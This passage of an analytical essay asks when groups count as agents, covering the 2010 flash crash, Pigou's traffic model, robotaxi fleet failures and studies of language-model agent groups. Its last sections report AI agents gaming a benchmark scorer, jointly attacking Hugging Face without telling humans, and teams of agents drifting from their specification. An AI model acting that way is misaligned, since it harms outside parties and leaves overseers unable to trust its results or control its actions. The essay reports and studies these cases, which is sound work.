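High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, were among those who bought the contracts at first, but they normally avoid holding much for long. The 16 accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues put in this category never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, far fewer than the fund wanted to sell. An early version of their paper, released in December 2010, describes a "hot potato" effect in which these traders rapidly passed contracts among themselves. This raised trading volume without adding lasting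 buyers, and the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster.

By 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate that sales of 1,100 contracts by several participants pushed the index future down 12.75 points in about half a second. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still place, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

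The pause stopped the fall in the E-mini, but some individual shares and funds kept falling, partly because of standing orders to sell when prices dropped. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Most securities had returned to normal prices by 3:08 p.m. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and described how traders who exploit price differences between markets spread the disruption.

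People still disagree about how much the high-frequency traders contributed to the crash. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation had not convinced everyone in the industry. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude in a 2014 version of their paper that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. They found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes was the same as on the previous three days. The traders' usual trading had a different effect when the fund was selling so much and so few others were buying.

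The crash is therefore a clear case of emergent behaviour, but nothing suggests that falling prices were the market's goal. If they had been, we would expect the market to have found a way to keep falling after the pause. Nor does the recovery show that the market's goal was to maintain a correct price. Individual traders buying at low prices in their own interest is enough to explain why prices rose.

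A five-second pause would have no such effect on Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs. The programs' ratings and last prices would be unchanged, so they would keep charging as much as before. Replacing one program would work better, at least until the new pair had learned to keep prices high.

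## Emergent behaviour in fleets of automated vehicles

People use the word "fleet" for several arrangements of automated vehicles, and the case for treating the vehicles as one agent differs between them.

- In a dispatched fleet, one controller decides which car takes which trip, where empty cars wait and when they return to the depot.
- In a cloned fleet, every car runs a copy of the same driving policy and decides for itself what to do.
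- In mixed traffic, cars from different makers share a road but have no controller or policy in common.

The case for treating a fleet as one agent is strongest when a controller dispatches the cars. The controller records where the cars are, has an objective such as short waits for passengers, and can send another car if one breaks down. This comes close to List and Pettit's definition of an agent, and a model with a single decision-maker may well be a valid causal abstraction of the fleet. But the company's engineers wrote the goal into the controller, so it is not emergent.

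In a fleet of cars with identical software, each car is only trying to complete its own trip, and two cars can get in each other's way. The fleet can still look equally unified, since anyone who has watched one car can guess what the others would do in the same place. The cars' policy stays the same between software updates, so Jørgensen and colleagues' result about fixed policies also counts against treating the cars, without their engineers, as an agent.

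The case for treating a group as one agent is weakest for mixed traffic. Like a market, mixed traffic consists of parties that compete for a scarce resource, road space, and nobody manages the whole.

Robotaxi services usually combine central dispatching with shared driving software in every car. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but the company, which is based in the US and owned by Alphabet, also positions empty cars and employs people who answer the cars' requests for help. When something goes wrong in its fleet, the cause may be the driving software, the dispatching or the support staff.

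### A quantity that traffic minimises

Even mixed traffic can behave as if it had a goal. The standard example goes back to 1920, when the economist Arthur Pigou wrote about a choice between two roads. Suppose a very large number of drivers must get from a suburb to the city. The long road always takes 1 hour. The short road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes half an hour with half of them and 1 hour with all of them. As long as anyone is on the long road, the short road is faster. If each driver wants the quickest trip for themselves, they all end up on the short road and take 1 hour.

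Their choices minimise this quantity:

x²/2 + (1 − x)

When a few drivers move from the long road to the short one, the travel time of each driver who moves changes by x − 1 hours. The quantity also changes at the rate x − 1 as x grows, so any move that saves a driver time lowers the quantity, which reaches its minimum when x = 1.

The average travel time is a different quantity:

x² + (1 − x)

As drivers switch to the short road, the average travel time changes at the rate 2x − 1, where x is the share of drivers already on it. Switching changes a driver's own travel time by x − 1. The additional x is the delay the driver causes to everyone already on the short road, which a selfish driver has no reason to consider. The average is lowest when the drivers split evenly between the two roads.

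| Share on the short road (x) | Quantity the drivers minimise | Average travel time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Nobody cares about x²/2 + (1 − x), and nothing on the roads represents it, so minimising it is an as-if goal. It even passes a simple restoration test. If the police send half the drivers down the long road one morning, the drivers will return to the short road once the police leave, and the quantity will fall back to its minimum.

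But the drivers' own aims predict this too, and they continue to predict what drivers do when circumstances change. Suppose the city adds a toll to the short road, and drivers dislike the toll as much as a half-hour delay. They will now split evenly between the roads, because x + 0.5 equals 1 when x is 0.5. An agent that cared only about the original quantity would ignore the toll and keep everyone on the short road. An analyst can add the toll to the formula, but only after working out how much each driver dislikes it.

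The example belongs to a class called potential games. Here, this means that a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a driver's own delay whenever that driver alone switches roads. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that a game has a potential if players choose routes and the delay on each road depends only on how many of them use it. The potential is the sum of the delays on each road as its traffic builds from zero to its actual level. The short road contributes x²/2 and the long road contributes 1 − x.

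Traffic that minimises the potential can have a longer average travel time than necessary. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if the delay on every road is a linear function of its traffic, selfish drivers take on average at most 4/3 of the lowest possible average time. Pigou's roads reach this limit, since selfish drivers average 1 hour and the best possible average is 0.75 hours. The ratio can be much larger if delays rise more steeply with traffic. If the short road took x¹⁰ hours, selfish drivers would still average 1 hour, while the best possible average would be about 0.28 hours.

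The two roads also show how a dispatched fleet differs from a cloned one. Suppose a company owns 40% of the cars and other drivers choose for themselves. If each company car takes the quickest road, everyone uses the short road and takes 60 minutes. A dispatcher minimising the company's total travel time would send half its cars down the long road. The short road would then carry 80% of the traffic and take 48 minutes, so the company's cars would average 54 minutes. An observer could detect the dispatcher because some cars would regularly take a road that was 12 minutes slower.

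### Jams without a bottleneck

Other traffic patterns don't minimise anything an analyst would want to call a goal. Most jams form where the road narrows or after an accident, but *Statistical Physics of Vehicular Traffic and Some Related Systems* also describes "phantom jams", which appear on crowded highways without an obvious cause when small fluctuations grow.

Sugiyama and colleagues deliberately produced a traffic jam in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (2008). They spaced 22 cars around a 230-metre circular track with no junctions or obstacles and asked the drivers to keep to about 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop. The jam then moved backwards around the track as cars joined it from behind and drove away from its front.

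The cause is how drivers react to the car ahead. If one driver slows slightly, the driver behind notices a moment later and has to brake a little harder, and so does the next. When cars are far apart, the gaps absorb these differences. Above a certain density, each driver passes on a larger disturbance than they received.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with more than 20 vehicles, one of which could drive itself. The automated car kept a steadier speed than the traffic around it by letting the gap in front widen and shrink instead of matching every change in the speed of the car ahead. This was enough to damp the waves, even though people drove all the other cars as usual.

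In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium tried this on a public freeway, putting 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, as *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes. The team trained more than 150 drivers for the five days of tests, and cameras along the road tracked the surrounding traffic. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that a single car in one of the four lanes reduced swings in speed and made the speeds of nearby vehicles more alike.

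The freeway result is more impressive than the track result, because other drivers could change lanes and enter or leave the road. But smoothing traffic around one car is far from removing congestion. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) reports nine weeks of weekday morning data collected from the same freeway in 2024, which still contained many stop-and-go waves.

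A jam has no objective that it would pursue by other means if blocked, though some of its features might suggest agency. It can outlast every car in it, as a company outlasts its staff, and it would probably return if the automated car went back to driving like the others. But while that car damps the wave, the other drivers do nothing to bring the jam back. They keep reacting to the car ahead, which explains both why the wave forms and why it dies down.

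### Parked cars that honked at each other

In the summer of 2024, people living beside a San Francisco parking lot complained that Waymo's empty cars were honking at each other at all hours. One neighbour told the Los Angeles Times that he found the honking funny at first (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024).

Waymo's robotaxis honked at each other because of software meant to prevent low-speed crashes, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024). A car would honk if another came too close while reversing towards it. *Waymo driverless cars have gotten inexplicably chatty* quotes the company as saying, "we didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots."

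On a street, the rule gives a human driver a useful warning. In the lot, cars with the same rule were manoeuvring in a small space, and the reversing car had no driver to warn. The honking was emergent, since a car alone in the lot would have had nothing to honk at, but there is no sign that the fleet was trying to make noise.

Waymo tried to stop the honking by updating its driving software. IoT World Today's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking* (2024) covered a mid-August update, but NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reported that the honking continued after at least two updates. Changing how the cars parked might also have worked, because the honking rule caused trouble only when they were close together.

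### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion.

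According to figures from a March 2026 city hearing, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, and just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The company recorded 1,593 stoppages, so some cars must have stopped more than once. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires.

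This happened because the cars followed a rule to ask for confirmation and wait. The rule causes little delay when few cars use it, but a queue can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. For example, if staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive, 300 will be waiting after half an hour, and a new request will take three minutes to reach the front. Each request delays the ones behind it, much as each driver on Pigou's short road delays the others.

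The cars also blocked each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that staff may need to free certain cars before others can move. He says this could be difficult if the system treats each car as independent, though he presents this part of his analysis as speculation.

Waymo made changes at more than one level. During the outage, it suspended its service, told the cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began updating the driving software to give cars more information about power cuts and let them cross dark intersections more decisively. According to SFCTA, Waymo also gave its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

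Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's account, since each car was following its rule. But changing the rule can still help, because the staff have less work when cars need fewer confirmations.

The fleet behaved most like an agent when Waymo's managers recognised the problem and took every car off the road. An analyst who did not count the managers as part of the fleet would have seen only cars waiting for answers.

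### When every car has the same weakness

A shared weakness can stop many cars at once even if they don't affect each other. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction".

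Baidu had still not explained the cause or the fix in September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site iFeng, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule requiring each car to stop where it was. FintecDaily repeats a passenger's account that customer service reported a network fault. This is consistent with the column's explanation, but neither is an official finding.

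If the explanation is right, the outage was not emergent in Hammond and colleagues' sense. Each car would have stopped after losing its connection even if it had been the only robotaxi in Wuhan, so the hundred cars stopped independently. In San Francisco, how long a car waited depended on how many others were asking for help. More remote staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they could not have helped the cars in Wuhan, which they had no way to contact.

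The only fix that anyone outside Baidu can confirm was a service-wide one in Wuhan, where the company stopped taking bookings across the city, then quietly resumed in some outlying districts in August. iFeng also describes a draft national standard that would require each car to respond sensibly on its own when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 also involved a fault the cars shared. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that seven of the company's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo then recalled all 3,871 cars in its fleet. According to the recall filing, the software could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or fail to recognise a construction zone. Copies of a faulty policy could all enter the same closure without reacting to each other,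 even though their behaviour might look coordinated.

Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November, three more cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another moved to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban will last until Waymo proves that it has corrected the problem (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). On 20 November, Waymo issued another recall, which it again handled with a software update (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

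One update can correct a mistake in thousands of cars, whereas human drivers would each have to learn the lesson separately. But because the cars all run the same driving policy, if an update doesn't work, every car still has the fault. Regulators and managers could respond by taking the whole fleet off freeways, even before anyone knew how to correct the policy.

### A queue and a dead end

During San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, a line of Waymo cars waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Human drivers gradually realised that the cars weren't moving and overtook them one by one, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). This resembles the example of driverless cars blocking a narrow street, except that these cars had room to pass.

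Waymo blamed extreme congestion and did not say which rule kept the cars in line. Each car may have treated the one ahead as part of an ordinary queue, which is usually correct. The company first sent roadside staff to clear the cars. Some cars had run out of battery and needed towing, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*.

In Atlanta, the problem seems to have been where the cars were going rather than how they drove. In May 2026, residents of a dead-end street complained that empty Waymo cars were driving in one after another, turning around and leaving. A single car doing this would hardly have attracted attention, but one resident told WSB-TV that about 50 had come through between 6 and 7 one morning (*Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers*).

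Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta (*Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*) that it positions cars near busy areas so they can respond quickly to demand. It said it had worked with its fleet partner to correct the routing, but didn't identify the instruction that sent the cars to that street.

One resident put a children's safety sign in the road, which blocked the way to the turning circle. At one point, eight cars were stuck there trying to turn around. A dispatcher tracking the fleet's situation should have started sending cars elsewhere, but this one evidently didn't do so in time to prevent the jam. A fleet with a controller therefore responds to a disturbance as an agent would only if the controller receives information about the disturbance and can change its instructions.

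## Groups of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to decide what to do. Developers can run many copies of one model, give them different roles and let them exchange messages in ordinary language. Unlike driverless cars and pricing programs, these agents can delegate work, make promises and object to a plan. A group of them might therefore resemble a company more than a market or a traffic jam.

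### Teams that lose sight of a rule

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic trains its models to follow Claude's constitution, a published specification of how they should behave. The researchers wanted to know whether a team would follow it as closely as a single agent does.

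In each of the 12 tasks, departing from the constitution can help the business. In ten of them, a client asks an AI consultancy for a proposal. These ten draw on cases in which US federal agencies took action against companies. For example, one client is a regional bank that wants a larger market share and higher profits. Countrywide Financial faced a $355 million settlement over discriminatory lending in pursuit of the same aims. The other two tasks involve writing software. One program recommends news articles, and the false stories in its data tend to attract more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

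In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns email one another, and one specialist writes the proposal. In the software team, a project manager divides up the work and the coding agents approve each other's contributions. The single agent does the whole task itself. An AI grader scored the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on how well they followed the constitution. For the software, the researchers directly measured results such as the share of recommended articles that were false.

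The teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on following the constitution. On the 1–7 scale for following the constitution, single agents running on Opus 4.1 scored an average of 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused tasks more often, and a refusal received a perfect score, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed all refusals. The researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the AI grader's scores of 0.85 and 0.42.

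The transcripts suggest that narrow sub-tasks were one cause. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents given sub-tasks such as projecting finances or searching the web completed them without considering whether the whole plan was acceptable. In the news task, single agents usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams usually left the safeguards out.

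Objections also failed to reach the agents that could act on them. In the consultancy, agents working on their own sub-tasks ignored emails that raised concerns, then stopped writing to the senders. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore heard mostly from those willing to take part. In one run of the news task, a reviewing agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though the reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm.

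Such a team has a fairly good claim to be an agent under the four questions for judging a case. Its boundary is clear because the researchers chose its members. One objective, serving the client, fits its behaviour across ten very different requests. The team also compensates for a disturbance, since it still writes the proposal when some agents refuse. But its goal is not emergent, because every agent was given the task of helping the client. The goal in Riedl's guessing game was not emergent either.

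On the fourth question, the team's behaviour would surprise someone who had tested only a single agent on the whole task, but would be less surprising to someone who knew which sub-task each agent had and whose emails it read. Shen and colleagues also explain the behaviour in terms of the members and their relations. The team lacks a rule that makes someone judge the finished plan, and it can go wrong in that way without having a goal of its own.

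The gap also depends on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a later model, Opus 4.5. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on the constitution, or on the corresponding measure for software. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

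The gap nearly closed in two settings, so it is not an inevitable result of working in a team. In the news task, Opus 4.5's behavior improved by the same amount alone and in teams, so the gap did not change. A developer who tested only single agents could not have known whether the gap would nearly close or stay the same.

Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, showed a gap similar to Opus 4.1's, but two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on Anthropic's constitution with or without a team. GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams worked badly. Since OpenAI does not train its models on that constitution, Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's specification and found differences in only some scenarios.

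Shen and colleagues also note that their study covers only two kinds of work, and that real projects involve many more documents and complications. They acknowledge that enforcement actions are an imperfect guide to what is wrong, and that the human raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists. The researchers therefore claim only that there are realistic situations in which a model follows its specification when it works alone but not when it works in a team.

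### A majority that sustains itself

Unlike the consultancy's agents, which had different jobs, the agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) all had the same task, which was to choose between two opinions. Most experiments used 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' opinions and asked which opinion it supported. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, including its own answers.

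The researchers tried 100 pairs of opinions on nine models: four of Alibaba's Qwen models, two of Google's Gemma 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 mini. Most pairs were political, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", but a few were harmless, such as pizza and pasta. For almost every model and pair, one formula described the chance that an agent would pick opinion A:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

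Here m, the group's lean, is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total number of agents. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The conformity β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is the agents' own bias, which is positive if they favour A. The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1.

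Suppose β is 2 and the agents favour A, but 45 of the 50 currently support B. Then m is −0.8, and 10% of the agents support A.

| Bias towards A (h) | Chance that an agent picks A | Effect on the majority for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.3% | It grows slightly |
| 0.4 | 16.8% | It shrinks |

When 10% of agents support A, agents with the weaker bias pick A less than 10% of the time, so B gains support. On average, the group settles with about 94% of its agents supporting B, even though they would be more likely to pick A if the group were evenly split. With the stronger bias, A gains support until it has a large majority.

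The group's lean stops changing, on average, when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. De Marzo and colleagues calculate how strong the bias can be before no such resting point remains on the side that the agents disfavour. At that limit, the curve on the right of the equation only just touches the straight line on the left, so the two have the same slope. This happens when m² = 1 − 1/β, and putting that value back into the equation gives the largest bias that a contrary majority can survive:

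|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

The function artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is 0.707 − ½ × 0.881, or about 0.27, so the majority for B lasts when h is 0.2 but not when it is 0.4. If β is 1 or less, agents do not follow each other strongly enough for any contrary majority to last.

De Marzo and colleagues call the region below this limit metastable, because a majority there can last a very long time even though the agents lean the other way. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this region for the larger Gemma model, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the theory, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with about 95% of agents holding the opinion they were biased against. The calculated limit correctly separated the pairs whose majority lasted from those whose majority broke down.

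They also showed that a group can retain the effects of its past even when its members have no memory. In one experiment, they added 35 agents that always supported the less favoured opinion to a group of 50 ordinary agents. The ordinary agents switched to that opinion and kept it after the researchers removed the 35. Two groups with identical members can therefore hold opposite opinions because of their different histories. The group's "memory" is the current list of opinions, which each agent reads before answering. The Kelly bettors' market similarly stored past evidence in the distribution of wealth.

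Judged by the four questions, the group has a clear boundary, and much of what it does fits the objective of agreement. It also restores agreement after a small disturbance. If two or three agents in a lasting majority switch sides, the others still see a large majority, and the switchers are likely to return. But the formula for a single agent already predicts all this. Each agent also responds the same way to a given list throughout the experiment, so Jørgensen and colleagues' result on fixed policies counts against treating the group as an agent.

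The experiment supports testing agents together more strongly than it supports attributing a goal to the group. An agent's tendency to conform has no effect until the agent sees other agents' opinions, so a developer who questions it alone will not find that tendency.

De Marzo and colleagues call these lasting majorities "misaligned", meaning only that the group has settled on a different opinion from the one it would reach from an even split. The term would also cover such a majority for pasta. The agents only had to state an opinion, with little or no reasoning beforehand, and did not have to act on it. Five versions of the prompt all produced the same S-shaped curve, but the wording sometimes changed β and h enough to move a pair in or out of the metastable region. The shares of 60% and 30% are therefore specific to these opinions and prompts.

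### How the size of a group changes its choice

The agents in that experiment saw everyone's opinion at once. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that meet in pairs. Each agent chooses one of two words, and both gain 100 points if they choose the same word or lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five meetings, but its instructions do not mention a wider group or ask it to help everyone agree.

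The groups nevertheless tended to agree on a single word, and it was not always the one their members had favoured at first. Flint and colleagues used eleven word pairs and four models, and compared each model's first choice, made before it had any memories, with the outcomes of 1,000 runs for groups of 24. Some groups developed a preference although their members had started out neutral, while others exaggerated or reversed their members' preference. For example, one Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay" as a first choice, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

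All four models had nearly identical initial preferences between "her" and "his". But groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most of the agents' memories, so either word can win. In a large group, lucky streaks in different meetings tend to cancel out, so the result depends on how agents respond to their memories. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another. In a few combinations, including large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young", the agents never settled on a word.

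A safety test on ten agents could therefore give the wrong impression of how a thousand would behave. Even so, the members' individual behavior explains the group's preference. An agent that remembers up to five past meetings can have 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate whole groups. The simulations closely matched groups that ran on the models themselves.

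A "neutral" agent is thus neutral only in its first choice. Its later choices can favour one word, for instance if it switches more readily to "her" than to "his". On the fourth question, a full account of the members predicts the group's choice, so an emergent bias is not evidence that the group has a goal of its own. The agents try to match each other to earn points for themselves, and nothing suggests that the group would try another way to establish its word if the rules prevented it.

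### Agents that formed an organisation

Researchers put the agents together in these three studies, but in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work alone began to cooperate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

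OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could break into software. Each task allowed agents to exploit only one specified weakness, and an estimated 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into that way. On 8 July, an agent given one of these impossible tasks asked for help on what became a shared message board. By the end of 13 July, agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Many agents aimed to find a general way to get the benchmark's automated scorer to pass them.

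The agents soon developed an organisation that nobody had designed. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the newcomer became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often delegated parts of the work. Nine of the 30 agents the researchers sampled had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Other agents, not the coordinator, led the attack on Hugging Face.

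Agents also developed rules for sharing work. A project could have an "owner", and agents could call for a "hold" or issue a "veto". When the owner of a shared resource stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before taking over. The owner later returned and thanked the agent. The rules worked less well when one agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and then went ahead.

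Some agents risked their own tasks to gain information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and pressured them to take part in such experiments. One agent promised to help, then tried to put it off for two hours. It had earlier reasoned that "We should obey collective", and it seems to have gone ahead after another agent reminded it of its promise. But another agent, which had proposed a type of experiment, cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

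### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues asked AI agents to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could be counted under several motives. The analysis found that 97 wanted to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Most therefore had a reason connected with their own task, even if they also cared about the others.

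The agents thought that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using such a scorer. This mistaken belief spread through the board and guided much of the work. Individual agents held it too, so it was not the kind of group belief that the risk committee can have.

Investigators also disagree about motives, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares their accounts. Hugging Face thought the attackers wanted the benchmark's reference solutions, whereas METR and OpenAI emphasised the agents' beliefs about the scorer.

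Some agents refused. *Deviant Machines* quotes an agent, cited in OpenAI's report, that called the activity "clearly unethical" and added "We won't". Wijk and colleagues describe another that decided the attack was malicious and stayed out. A third took part but held back from a step that could have disrupted Hugging Face's systems. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed.

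More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it, although many recognised that it was outside their task. The researchers found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

These findings call for some caution because AI agents did most of the analysis. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues caught the analysis agents making errors, and warn that the analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents in the incident coordinated. The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident.

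### Whether the message board became an agent

News reports often treated the agents as one thing. In *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, CBS News quoted David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher whose organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. He compared AI swarms to bees, which he said have a "hivemind" and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind".

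Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, makes a more careful case for a higher-level entity, which he calls the Board to distinguish it from the message board as a piece of software. He gives it four features:

- It is emergent, because nobody set up an agent called the Board.
- It persists, because projects, assignments and conventions outlasted the agents that began them.
- It is one entity with different roles inside it, such as owners, recruiters and coordinators.
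- It is normatively effective, meaning that agents treated what came from the Board as a reason to act.

The last feature, which Grinbaum calls self-transcendence, is the most distinctive. The agents created an order through their messages and then encountered it as an outside authority. His main example is the reluctant agent's remark about obeying the collective. He does not take such remarks as proof of what caused the agents' behaviour, or claim that the Board had a right to be obeyed. Drivers in a traffic jam also create something that constrains them, but they receive no command from it that they can discuss or refuse.

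Grinbaum accepts that the Board falls short of being a corporate agent. Its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous and it had no unified procedure for making decisions. On List and Pettit's account, the last of these matters most. Agents could veto a proposal, but no rule turned their messages into a judgment that bound them all. He also argues that journalists made the Board easier to understand by turning it into a character that "wanted" and "decided" things. He warns that this can draw attention away from the people who designed and supervised the agents, though it does not settle who could be liable.

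The evidence on the first two of the four questions points in different directions. The group's boundary is unclear because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and only some found the board. Yet one objective fits much of what the participants did, even as their methods changed. They worked on several ways to mislead the scorer, and hundreds turned to Hugging Face when that looked more promising. This behavior is more flexible than that of a market in a crash or cars in a queue. But the agents with impossible tasks each had this objective before they met.

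The third question is whether the group recovered from disturbances. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, well before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. A company that lost its managers would normally appoint new ones, but the group did not replace its coordinators well enough to keep the attack going at the same pace.

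This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many ordinary participants disappeared along with the coordinators. A company that lost much of its staff overnight might also nearly stop working. The attack had also produced little useful information about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. There is also some evidence that the group's practices persisted. After 13 July, another set of agents found the board and adopted a convention that the first group had developed. Agents had handed work to one another before, as when the founder gave its notes to the coordinator. The Board could therefore preserve information and customs better than it could maintain a large project.

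A simpler explanation is that the agents were alike and had the same incentive. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model facing the same impossible task are likely to have similar ideas about what to do, and each gains if any of them finds a general way to pass.

An earlier episode fits this explanation. Agents had used another board before July, and *Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI erased it while rebuilding the service after an outage on 4 July. Agents set up a new one four days later. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent that started the main board first intended to use the service for other purposes, and thought of asking for help only after it concluded that its task was impossible. Such an agent would start a board whether or not an earlier group had existed, so the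 new board does not show that a group restored itself.

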